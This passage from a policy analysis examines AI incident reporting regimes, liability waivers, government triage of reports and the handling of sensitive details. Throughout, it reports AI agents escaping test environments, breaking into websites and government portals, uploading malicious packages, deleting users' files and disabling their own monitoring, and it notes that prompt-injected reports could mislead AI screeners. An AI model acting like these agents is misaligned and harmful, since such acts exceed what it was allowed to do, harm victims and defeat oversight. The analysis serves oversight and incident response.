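The US railways copied the aviation system closely, even using NASA to collect the reports, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Some later left because they thought the system wasn't working. So a trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality don't guarantee participation. The FAA had involved airlines and pilots early in the design of its system, and it runs another voluntary programme in partnership with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. AI developers are also more secretive with one another about safety than airlines are.

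The US government's automated exchange of cyber threat indicators provides a second warning. CISA runs the exchange, which passes on technical signs of attack, such as malicious internet addresses. The 2015 information-sharing Act protects companies that use the exchange. The homeland security department's inspector general found in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2024) that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants was at its lowest since 2017. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contributed data.

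The Act's protections were in force throughout that period, so a loss of legal protection can't explain the fall. A more likely explanation is that participants got too little out of the exchange (B in the model). Raw indicators are hard to use without context, and the auditors attributed part of the decline to one large contributor leaving. This weakens the case for treating renewal of the Act as the main task. Companies may need legal protection before they will share anything, but they also need to receive something useful.

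### What duties achieve

American law requires medical device manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. This duty produces a great many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers reporting under it submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database.

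The reports are often late, though. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports filed between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within 30 days and about 9% after more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates. These figures cover only events that the manufacturers reported.

In 1986, US manufacturers of medical devices had a duty to report problems, but hospitals did not. The US General Accounting Office found that year that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. An AI law that covers only developers could similarly miss problems that occur where the systems are used.

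The best evidence that duties can reduce harm comes from laws on data breaches. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when American states adopted these laws to estimate that they cut identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. Wei and Heim describe a later study by Kesari of stricter laws, which also require companies to report breaches to the state attorney general. It found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft on average.

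Both effects are modest, and neither study measured whether companies reported honestly. The laws might work because people who receive a notice cancel their cards, or because companies improve security to avoid sending one. Only the second explanation would apply under an AI law that keeps reports confidential, since the victims of an AI agent might never receive a notice.

Kesari also found that companies exploited a gap in some states' laws. These laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the gap. Car makers have used vague duties in a similar way. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over, manufacturers denied defects or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled its cars for a fault it had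 denied. California's exemption for deception in tests designed to elicit it leaves AI developers similar room to dispute what they must report.

### Systems that combine the two

Few reporting systems are meant both to help an industry learn and to punish its members. Wei and Heim explain that the two aims require opposite designs, because a company will not freely report its mistakes to an agency that might fine it for them. They suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems. Aviation already has two. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, and pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA.

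In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A legal duty to report only serious harm would miss most of the events a hospital could learn from, while a duty to report everything would expose staff to punishment over events that hurt nobody. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, it makes sense to require reports of the few that cause serious harm and rely on legally protected voluntary reports for most of the rest.

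The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) instead combines a duty to report with legal protection for the reports. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Regulators generally can't use a report for enforcement against the company that sent it, and nobody can use it as evidence in a lawsuit or obtain it under public-records law. If a company doesn't report, CISA can demand the information and then subpoena it, and may pass what it obtains by subpoena to regulators and prosecutors.

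This is a clever bargain because the same facts are protected if the company hands them over on time and exposed if the government has to extract them. It increases both s and P. There is no record to judge it by yet, because the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026. CIRCIA would also cover only some AI incidents, since it deals with attacks on infrastructure operators and not with models that misbehave in a developer's tests.

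A new reporting duty would also add to the many that already exist. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and some of these requirements duplicate one another. A company that has to fill in more separate forms during an emergency can take less care over each.

### The American sequence of autumn 2026

The Trump administration has tried persuasion, threats and leniency within about six weeks. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration might also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security.

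The threats began on 9 October, when the Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa applications by demanding that companies disclose incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its leaders warned the following week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October but discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

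In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of that law and had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so he was asking companies to disclose their failures voluntarily while investigating them over such failures.

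The subpoenas don't show that the FTC was punishing candour, since its investigation began in the summer, before the task force existed. But a company lawyer would still advise caution. Pilots in 1975 had the same worry about the FAA, and the solution was to have another agency collect the reports.

The administration became more lenient on 12 November, when the task force discussed legal protection for infrastructure operators that report attacks, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). After the meeting, the task force went further and urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a newsletter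 from a Washington research institute. The task force also argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date.

Accounts differ on who would benefit. The newsletter describes companies affected by AI-driven attacks, which fits the Reuters report's concern for infrastructure operators. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French technology news site LeMagIT, describes AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. A power company that reports a break-in is a victim, and fining it for an outdated password policy would discourage reports about attackers. It has a much stronger claim to leniency than a developer whose agent broke in, because the developer is responsible for the harm.

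*White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported that on 7 December the White House told regulatory agencies to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take any lawful steps needed to encourage voluntary sharing. Each agency therefore has to work out what it can promise companies that share information, and those companies will have to read the terms from several agencies.

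### Regulators, lawsuits and publicity

A company that discloses a failure may be fined by regulators, sued by victims and abandoned by customers. Different laws deal with each of these risks, though politicians often talk about "liability protection" as if it were one thing.

| Scheme | Regulators | Private lawsuits | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's ASRS | FAA waives the penalty if the pilot meets its conditions | No waiver, but NASA removes names | NASA publishes reports without names |
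| 2015 information-sharing Act | They may not use shared information in enforcement | Covers the act of sharing, not the failure itself | Exempt from public-records law |
| CIRCIA | They generally may not use the report in enforcement | Nobody may use the report as evidence, but victims can still sue | Exempt from public-records law |
| State AI laws | No waiver | No waiver | Exempt from public-records law |
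| Task force's November advice | At least 12 months of flexibility from federal agencies | No waiver | No protection |

This makes the November advice look less generous. Suppose that the model's liability of 10 consists of 3 from regulators, 5 from lawsuits and 2 from bad publicity. If regulators waived everything they could impose, s would be only 0.3. Reporting would still cost the company 6, compared with 4.5 for silence, so it would stay silent. American agencies also can't bind the EU or state attorneys general, so the full 3 might not be waived.

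Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, and that experts doubted whether existing American law covered rogue agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find and fix risks before it releases a model. This is a strong argument for liability, but the same expectation gives the company a reason to hide an incident after it happens, and a promise from regulators doesn't remove that reason.

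Fear of lawsuits can affect what companies record as well as what they report. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately document less if they expect their documents to be used in court. They also describe manufacturers using confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. According to a note published by the AI Incident Database, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes as incident reports but avoid the words "harm" and "incident", and product liability may make collection even harder. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though their answers may not match what they would do in practice.

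Waiving lawsuits takes money from the people who were hurt, although sometimes less than it seems. If the law waives all of the regulators' share and half of the damages in the same split, s is 0.55. Reporting then costs the company 3.5, compared with 4.5 for silence, so it reports and the victims receive 2.5. If the company had hidden the incident, they would have had a 30% chance of receiving 5, or 1.5 on average, so they gain from the waiver. But if the company would have reported anyway, the waiver costs them 2.5. The waiver also makes incidents cheaper for the company, so it has less reason to prevent them.

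ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a scheme in which companies would receive immunity only if they accepted outside audits and disclosed how they work. The audits make it more likely that someone discovers a hidden incident, which is a clear advantage over a waiver for reporting alone. The danger is that a company passes an easy audit and keeps the immunity.

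An AI safe harbor could take most of its terms from the aviation rules. It should cover near misses and minor incidents that the company reports within days, and exclude deliberate violations and serious harm. It should protect the report itself but leave regulators and victims free to use the same facts if they obtain them elsewhere. A company that leaves out something important or deletes its logs should lose the protection. Victims should learn promptly what happened to them, even if other details stay confidential.

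If the 12 months in the November advice are a fixed window, a company that reports in the eleventh month could face enforcement two months later over what it disclosed. The waiver should cover each report permanently, as the aviation waiver does. A temporary scheme could still stop accepting new reports after a year.

For serious harm, the case for a waiver is weak. The company has already injured someone, the authorities need to know, and evidence from breach laws suggests that a duty to report can reduce harm without a waiver. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. The power to investigate may matter more than the reporting requirement.

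### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI

The EU backs its reporting duty with large fines, but its experience in 2026 shows that reporting still depends heavily on whether companies think the duty applies. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It also filed an incident report about its agents' takeover of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But it filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems after a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

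One company therefore treated three incidents differently within a few months. It may have had good reasons, such as a difference in severity. But it would be a mistake to credit the law with the reports the company did file, because the duty may not have covered the Hugging Face breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also raises this doubt. The breach was already public by 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

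The AI Office has used its powers step by step. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission revealed that it had sent requests about the summer's break-ins to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

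These requests do not yet amount to a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October.

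Other developers will learn from what the Commission chooses to punish. If it fines OpenAI for an incomplete report, it raises the cost of hiding things, which is P in the model. Fining OpenAI only for the failure it disclosed would raise L and give other developers more reason to hide their own failures. The Commission can't ignore a dangerous failure just because the company disclosed it, but it could reduce the fine for a prompt and full report and publish the size of the reduction, so that other companies could see the benefit of reporting honestly.

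### Measuring what companies leave out

Researchers can't tell which approach works better just by counting reports. If reports double under a safe harbor, companies may be hiding less, having more incidents, or reporting trivial ones to get the legal protection. Researchers need to know what share of real incidents companies report, which requires someone other than the companies to look for incidents.

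Outside auditors could estimate what share of its incidents a developer reports. Suppose a developer reports 30 qualifying incidents in a year. Auditors search a copy of its logs without knowing which incidents it reported, and find 40, of which the developer had reported 24, or 60%. If the two searches were independent, the true total would be about 30 × 40 / 24 = 50. But incidents that are hard for the developer to find are probably hard for the auditors to find too, so the true total is likely to be higher than 50 and the share reported lower than 60%.

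Such searches are feasible, as Anthropic showed when it searched its own past transcripts in August. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House could ask them to publish this percentage.

Researchers would then need to measure how the percentage changes with the law. New York's and Illinois's duties begin in January 2027, so a baseline for 2026 is urgent. There are too few frontier developers to compare companies reliably, but an agency could offer a waiver for some randomly chosen kinds of near miss, then switch it to the other kinds after six months. If companies reported many more of whichever kinds were protected at the time, researchers could attribute the difference to the protection.

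Reviewers should test the quality of reports separately. Without knowing whether a report came in under a duty or a waiver, they could check whether it gives accurate dates, names the affected parties and explains the cause well enough for another developer to look for the same fault. The railway scheme and the threat-indicator exchange both lost participants who apparently saw little benefit, so reviewers should also ask recipients what they changed because of the reports. If companies under a duty report nearly every incident but give almost no explanation, regulators should keep the duty and add protection for the explanation. If audits keep finding serious incidents that companies did not report despite a generous waiver, larger waivers will not help, and the money would be better spent on more auditors.

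## Whether governments can sort and act on the reports they receive

Audits and safe harbors might get companies to report more, but government agencies would then have to read the reports, and there could be a lot of them. Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) that many researchers at frontier developers think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of AI agents escaped their test environments over the summer of 2026. A few of those escapes may have required a phone call within the hour, but most probably did not. More reports won't help an agency respond faster unless it can tell which ones are urgent.

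### Triage, step by step

Suppose a hospital tells CISA on a Friday evening that an AI agent has created an administrator account on its booking server. Triage would go roughly like this:

1. Verify. An official calls the hospital back on a publicly listed number and asks for the log entry that shows the new account. The aim is to establish that something happened, not why. Some reports will be mistaken or invented, as the Philadelphia police learned when an AI model sent them a false murder tip.
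2. Remove duplicates. The official searches for the account name and finds that two other hospitals have reported it. The three reports become one case, but the official keeps all of them, because the number of victims is itself evidence.
3. Score severity. The agent can still get in and the server holds patient data, so the case scores high.
4. Assign an owner. One named person becomes responsible for the case. Google described a similar role at NIST's May workshop: a central hub that keeps the running record of an incident, controls the main communication channels and notifies executives.
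5. Set a deadline. The hospitals should disable the account within an hour. The cause can wait until Monday.
6. Escalate. If the owner misses the deadline or lacks the power to act, the case goes to someone more senior. The agency should write down in advance what triggers this, because few people like waking their boss on a guess.

Officials should change the order of these steps when harm is continuing. During the opening call, the official can tell the first hospital to disable the account, before anyone has searched for duplicates or calculated a score.

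### Why most alarms are false

Urgent reports are rare, so even a good screen will mostly flag reports that aren't urgent. Take an invented batch of 1,000 reports, of which 5 are urgent. The screen catches 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These are averages over many such batches, which is why they include fractions:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
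| Not flagged | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

About 8% of the flagged reports are urgent, which may be acceptable. If a proper check costs $1,000 and catching an urgent case early prevents $1 million of harm, checking a flagged report prevents about $83,000 of harm on average. Checking an unflagged one prevents about $530, less than the check costs, though a quick glance might still be worthwhile. The difficulty is staff time. At six hours a check, 54 flagged reports would keep two analysts busy for a month, and the urgent cases could be anywhere in the queue.

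Better reports help a great deal. If clear descriptions and complete logs meant that the screen caught 95% of urgent reports and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, it would flag about 15 reports, nearly 5 of them urgent. The same two analysts could finish in just over a week.

Corroboration from other companies also helps. Suppose the agency keeps the original screen but asks other developers to search their logs for the same activity. Say there is a 60% chance that one of them finds it if the report is urgent, and a 2% chance of a coincidental match if it isn't. About 2.7 urgent reports and 1 false alarm would then have a match, so 73% of the flagged reports with a match would be urgent.

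But another 1.8 urgent reports would have no match. Governments should therefore review matched reports first but keep unmatched ones open, because no other victim can yet confirm the first report of a new attack. Matching reports must also be independent, since two companies that rely on the same monitoring product, or have read the same news article, may be repeating one mistake.

The definition of an incident affects the number of false alarms too. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, points out that a narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one creates needless work, and a complicated one wastes time on arguments over whether an event counts. To avoid these problems, its paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, setting out claims about why the model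 is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

This would make triage easier, because the official would know at once which safety claim had failed. It would work less well for a harm that nobody had thought to write a claim about.

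### Scoring severity

Companies already use severity scores internally. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* allows less than an hour to respond when an agent has harmed or is harming people or systems, and less than four hours when an agent has bypassed a policy and could cause harm if nobody intervenes. Fixed deadlines are useful, but the top severity level is very broad. Its definition includes unauthorised financial transactions and doesn't distinguish between a $5 purchase and a $5 million transfer.

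A government needs finer distinctions because it receives reports from many companies at once. It could ask whether the harm can continue, whether anyone can undo it, and how many others are exposed to the same fault. The table applies these questions to four cases from 2026, as they might have looked to an official who learned of them early.

| Incident | Could harm continue? | Can anyone undo it? | Who else is exposed? | Sensible priority |
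|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Yes, while people can download it | Partly, by replacing stolen credentials | Anyone who installs it | Immediate |
| GPT-5.6 deletes users' files and databases | Yes | Only if the user has a backup | Anyone who lets it delete files | Immediate check, then a public warning |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | The agent has finished, but the flaw is still open | The agency can fix the flaw but can't recall copied data | Perhaps sites with the same flaw | Same day |
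| A Claude model files a visa application | Yes, if the test is still running | Yes, the department can discard it | Few | Stop the test that day; the rest can wait |

The visa applications rank last, despite the attention they got from the White House. The deleted files rank near the top, even though that case involved no foreign hackers or government website. An official might reasonably disagree with some of these ratings, but with a written score, the official would at least have to explain why an embarrassing case should rank above a harmful one.

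Governments need to score their confidence in a report separately from its severity. If they combine the two, a vague report of something terrible and a well-documented report of something minor could both be rated "medium", even though the first needs a phone call and a form is enough for the second.

### What a usable report contains

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, from early 2025, lists 29 criteria for an AI incident report, seven of them mandatory. The full list covers the incident itself, the harm, the people and rights affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, and the system's task and output. The OECD wanted countries to be able to compare incidents while keeping their own laws.

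*AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, proposed that incident reports include five kinds of information: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. The paper, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on American reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

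The OECD's version is better for spotting trends across countries, because its categories are more detailed and come from systems that already classify AI incidents. CSET's is closer to what an investigator needs. Neither is mainly a tool for the first hour, when the official needs very little information but needs it to be right. A first report could fit on a phone screen:

- a name and number that someone will answer, day or night;
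- what happened and when, and whether it is still happening;
- whose systems or data are affected, and whether they know;
- the model, agent and version, if known;
- what the reporter has already done, and what help they need.

The longer OECD or CSET form could follow within days. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) calls for a framework that ties cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. Whether the answer would serve such a purpose is a good test for each question on a form. Details of the model's training data, for example, may help a researcher later but won't help a hospital during an incident, so they could wait for the longer form.

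In November, CISA expanded its incident reporting form to record attack techniques using standard codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). These codes should make duplicate reports easier to find, because two companies may describe the same break-in in different words. They suit control incidents less well, because a code can record that an agent stole a password but not that it did so without being told to.

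Existing public records fall well short of either form. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared them with records in aviation and cybersecurity. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for the May workshop, she recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure, along with a confidential way to submit reports.

### The October 2026 guidance

The last three of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 is to notify the government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly. It makes sense to list affected parties first, since they can take steps such as changing a password while the government is still deciding who should read the report.

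The guidance provides channels for telling all three agencies about control incidents and near misses, as Hoefer described. To make reports useful, it also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause and write an after-action report. Companies should rehearse reporting in drills and strengthen their controls before they restart an agent. Senior executives should take part in the decision to restart, once they know the risks.

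The three agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. They suggest that severity may depend on what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside or outside the company, and that some of the ten practices may apply only above a certain severity. But they leave "Incident Severity Scores" to future work. Until a common scale exists, one developer may rate an incident "high" that another would rate "medium", and an official who sorts reports by the companies' own ratings will put those from the company that rates most cautiously first.

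The agencies also describe control incidents inconsistently. The guidance counts an event even if it affects nobody outside the company. Four days later, NSA's press release (2026) described them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on the press release might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring but never left the company's systems.

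Parnes's complaint that the October guidance neglects victims is hard to deny, because NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The agencies advise developers to open a channel for affected outsiders, but that doesn't help a victim that doesn't know whose agents attacked it, as Hugging Face didn't at first. A small company in that position would need a single government number to call, and someone there who could ask every major developer to search its logs. The guidance provides neither, though it could still work quite well for developers.

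### What the May workshop found

NIST published its findings from the workshop in early November as Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. The report identifies gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. Besides the division of responsibilities, the areas it lists for future work include updating NIST's standard guide to cybersecurity incidents, developing new resources for model developers, and improving monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing.

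Speakers disagreed about how much of this is new. Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, thought responders could apply the usual planning cycle to new kinds of assets and failures. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applies but saw a weak point in each phase. For example, investigators may be unable to reproduce what an agent did unless someone captured the right records beforehand. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, goes further, holding that existing frameworks don't adequately cover unobservable decisions or uncontrollable behaviour, and that responders who misjudge an incident's scope may shut down far more than they need to.

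Saul's view seems mostly right for triage. An official can check a report, find duplicates and assign an owner in much the same way whether a person or an AI agent broke in. Specialists matter for containment. Saul himself gave the example of choosing between stopping an agent halfway through its work, going back to an earlier version of the model, and cutting off a source of information that other systems depend on.

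NIST planned at the workshop to start by updating cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and recommending how to respond to misuse and malfunction. The recommendations would emphasize national security and public safety. This is reasonable for a small team, but it could leave everyday harms, such as a model wrongly denying people benefits, without a severity scale or anyone responsible for them.

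The workshop also included a panel on who is responsible when AI agents are involved. One panellist worked for Hugging Face, which faced that question in practice two months later.

### A priority list and a backlog

AI officials could copy a triage system used in cybersecurity. Software companies and researchers record more than 40,000 new software flaws a year, far more than any organisation can fix at once. Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a standard identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it or reduce the risk. By the end of 2025 the catalogue contained about 1,500 flaws. Federal civilian agencies must deal with each by a deadline, and anyone else can use the list as a guide.

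Organisations fix listed flaws faster than others. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, reported in 2024 that they took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix others. The difference was much smaller in CISA's own 2023 figures, with listed flaws fixed an average of nine days sooner, or 36 days sooner on systems connected directly to the internet.

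The two sets of figures cover different organisations and use different measures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Listed flaws also tend to be more dangerous and better publicised, and many organisations would have fixed them quickly even without the list. Still, Bitsight found that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines, which suggests that a priority list works better when organisations are required to follow it.

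An equivalent for AI might list real-world agent failures that have already happened, the tools affected, and what to do about each. An entry could identify a testing tool that leaves a route to the internet open and give the setting that closes it. CISA's third condition would be the hardest to meet, because many faults in a model's behaviour have no reliable fix. The list could still include faults whose damage can be limited, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete files.

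NIST's National Vulnerability Database is a cautionary example. Its analysts add severity scores and product names to the public record of each flaw, but in February 2024 NIST cut back this work sharply. By May, 93% of the flaws published since then were still waiting for analysis, according to the security company VulnCheck. NIST hired a contractor and returned to its earlier pace, but submissions had risen by 32% during 2024, so the backlog continued to grow. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began prioritising those listed in CISA's catalogue, those in software the federal government uses, and those in other critical software.

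A small shortage of staff is enough to create a long backlog. If an office receives 50 reports a week and can handle 45, it will have 260 waiting after a year, and a new report will wait almost six weeks for its turn. An AI reporting office should therefore prioritize reports from its first day, and its budget should rise with the number of reports.

### Who would receive the reports

The offices that would handle AI reports have very different powers, and few could make a developer stop anything.

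| Recipient | Main work | What it can do with a report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Protecting civilian government networks and infrastructure | Warn victims and industry; give orders to federal civilian agencies | Can't order a private developer to act |
| NSA | Foreign intelligence and the security of military and intelligence systems | Compare the report with secret intelligence; advise industry | Little interest in harm without an adversary |
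| CAISSI | Testing AI models and developing standards | Test whether a model repeats the behaviour | No power to give orders, and about $10 million a year |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Fires, floods, earthquakes and other emergencies | Coordinate a local response; pass the report on | Can't order changes to a model |
| EU AI Office | Supervising general-purpose AI models | Demand information; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Its powers cover models on the EU market |

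CISA has the most relevant experience. It can subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable infrastructure systems and warn them. But it shrank from about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of frontier models. California's emergency managers know how to triage disasters but probably can't interpret an AI agent's logs.

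In November CISA told staff what senior officials need to know about major risks, how prepared the country is and whether the agency can respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This should help staff escalate cases sooner. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that, in a separate memo, CISA's acting chief told senior leaders to consider the agency's new operational priorities in every decision. But a third of CISA's staff have left, which will make such instructions harder to follow.

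CISA may soon have many more reports to read. In July, it expected that by September it would finish the rule requiring infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November, the rule was still awaiting White House review. CISA estimated in its 2024 draft that the rule would produce about 210,000 reports by 2033, or roughly 26,000 a year over eight years. The same staff would have to divide their attention between those reports and reports about AI agents.

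When reporting duties overlap, several agencies may also receive different versions of the same event. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of recent meetings on the rule, reports that energy and water companies face this problem. If nobody merges the reports, each agency may assume that another is calling the victim. A shared case number would be a simple fix. The first agency to receive a report would issue the number, and the company would put it on every later report.

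Agencies will probably want to use AI to sort reports. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI developers already rely almost entirely on AI to monitor agents in tests because there is too much data for people to read. AI could be very good at finding duplicates and drafting summaries. But a report about prompt injection may contain the malicious instructions themselves, and a model that reads it could follow them and mark the case as harmless. The October guidance advises companies not to depend only on AI to monitor their agents. Government offices should likewise have people read every report that could be serious, along with a random sample of those the AI rejects.

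### Testing whether triage works

Rechecking a random sample of rejected reports can reveal that a screening process misses many urgent ones. But urgent reports are so rare that finding none in the sample doesn't show the process works well. Suppose officials recheck 200 of the 946 unflagged reports in the earlier example and find nothing urgent. By standard statistics, the other 746 could still include about a dozen urgent reports.

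A better test would be for an inspector general to send 50 realistic but fake urgent reports through the usual channels over a year, and count how many reach someone able to act before the deadline. Some should arrive at night, and some should go to the wrong office. The inspector would have to step in before anyone woke a minister or shut down a hospital system. If 45 reports arrived in time, the success rate would be 90%, with a plausible range from just under 80% to the mid-90s. A test like this could have exposed the once-a-day inbox check that delayed Services Australia's response to OpenAI's email.

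Agencies should also have two officials score the same reports independently. If they often disagree, the scale needs clearer definitions. Each agency could publish quarterly figures on how long reports wait before a person reads them, how long they wait before someone with the power to act takes charge, how many led to a repair, a warning or a restriction, and the age of the oldest unopened report.

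## The risks of sharing dangerous details, company secrets and users' data

Even an agency that sorts its reports well will accumulate many sensitive ones. Some explain how to defeat a safeguard, others would reveal a company's plans to its rivals if leaked, and many contain conversations that customers thought were private.

Supporters of warning security agencies first are most worried about attackers learning dangerous details. Companies that favour voluntary sharing also worry about trade secrets and antitrust lawsuits, while advocates of public reports suspect that companies exaggerate these dangers to avoid embarrassment. Users' privacy gets less attention, perhaps because all four positions would give somebody more data.

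### Dangerous details

A report about a weakness is useful to attackers until someone fixes the weakness. A faulty server may take a week to fix, but some AI problems, such as dangerous expertise in a model whose weights are public, can't be completely fixed.

Collecting reports in one place also creates a target for hackers. In 2024 CISA disclosed that hackers had broken into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where chemical plants had filed assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen them. A national collection of AI incident reports would be at least as attractive to hackers.

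Four precautions reduce these risks, and each keeps something from the people trying to defend themselves.

| Precaution | How it works | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Each group receives only the version it needs | Small firms and independent researchers get the least detail |
| Redaction | The sender removes the steps that make an attack work | A way to test whether their own repair works |
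| Embargo until repair | Recipients stay silent until a fix is ready or a date passes | Time, if attackers already know about the flaw |
| Secure handling | The recipient encrypts reports, keeps the worst ones offline and records who reads them | Speed, and the ability to search all reports for a pattern |

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with biological weapons. Safety engineers at other developers and a few government testers need the exact text of the jailbreak to try it on their own models. A hospital that uses one of those models only needs to know which update to install and by when. The public can learn which model had the problem and whether the developer has fixed it.

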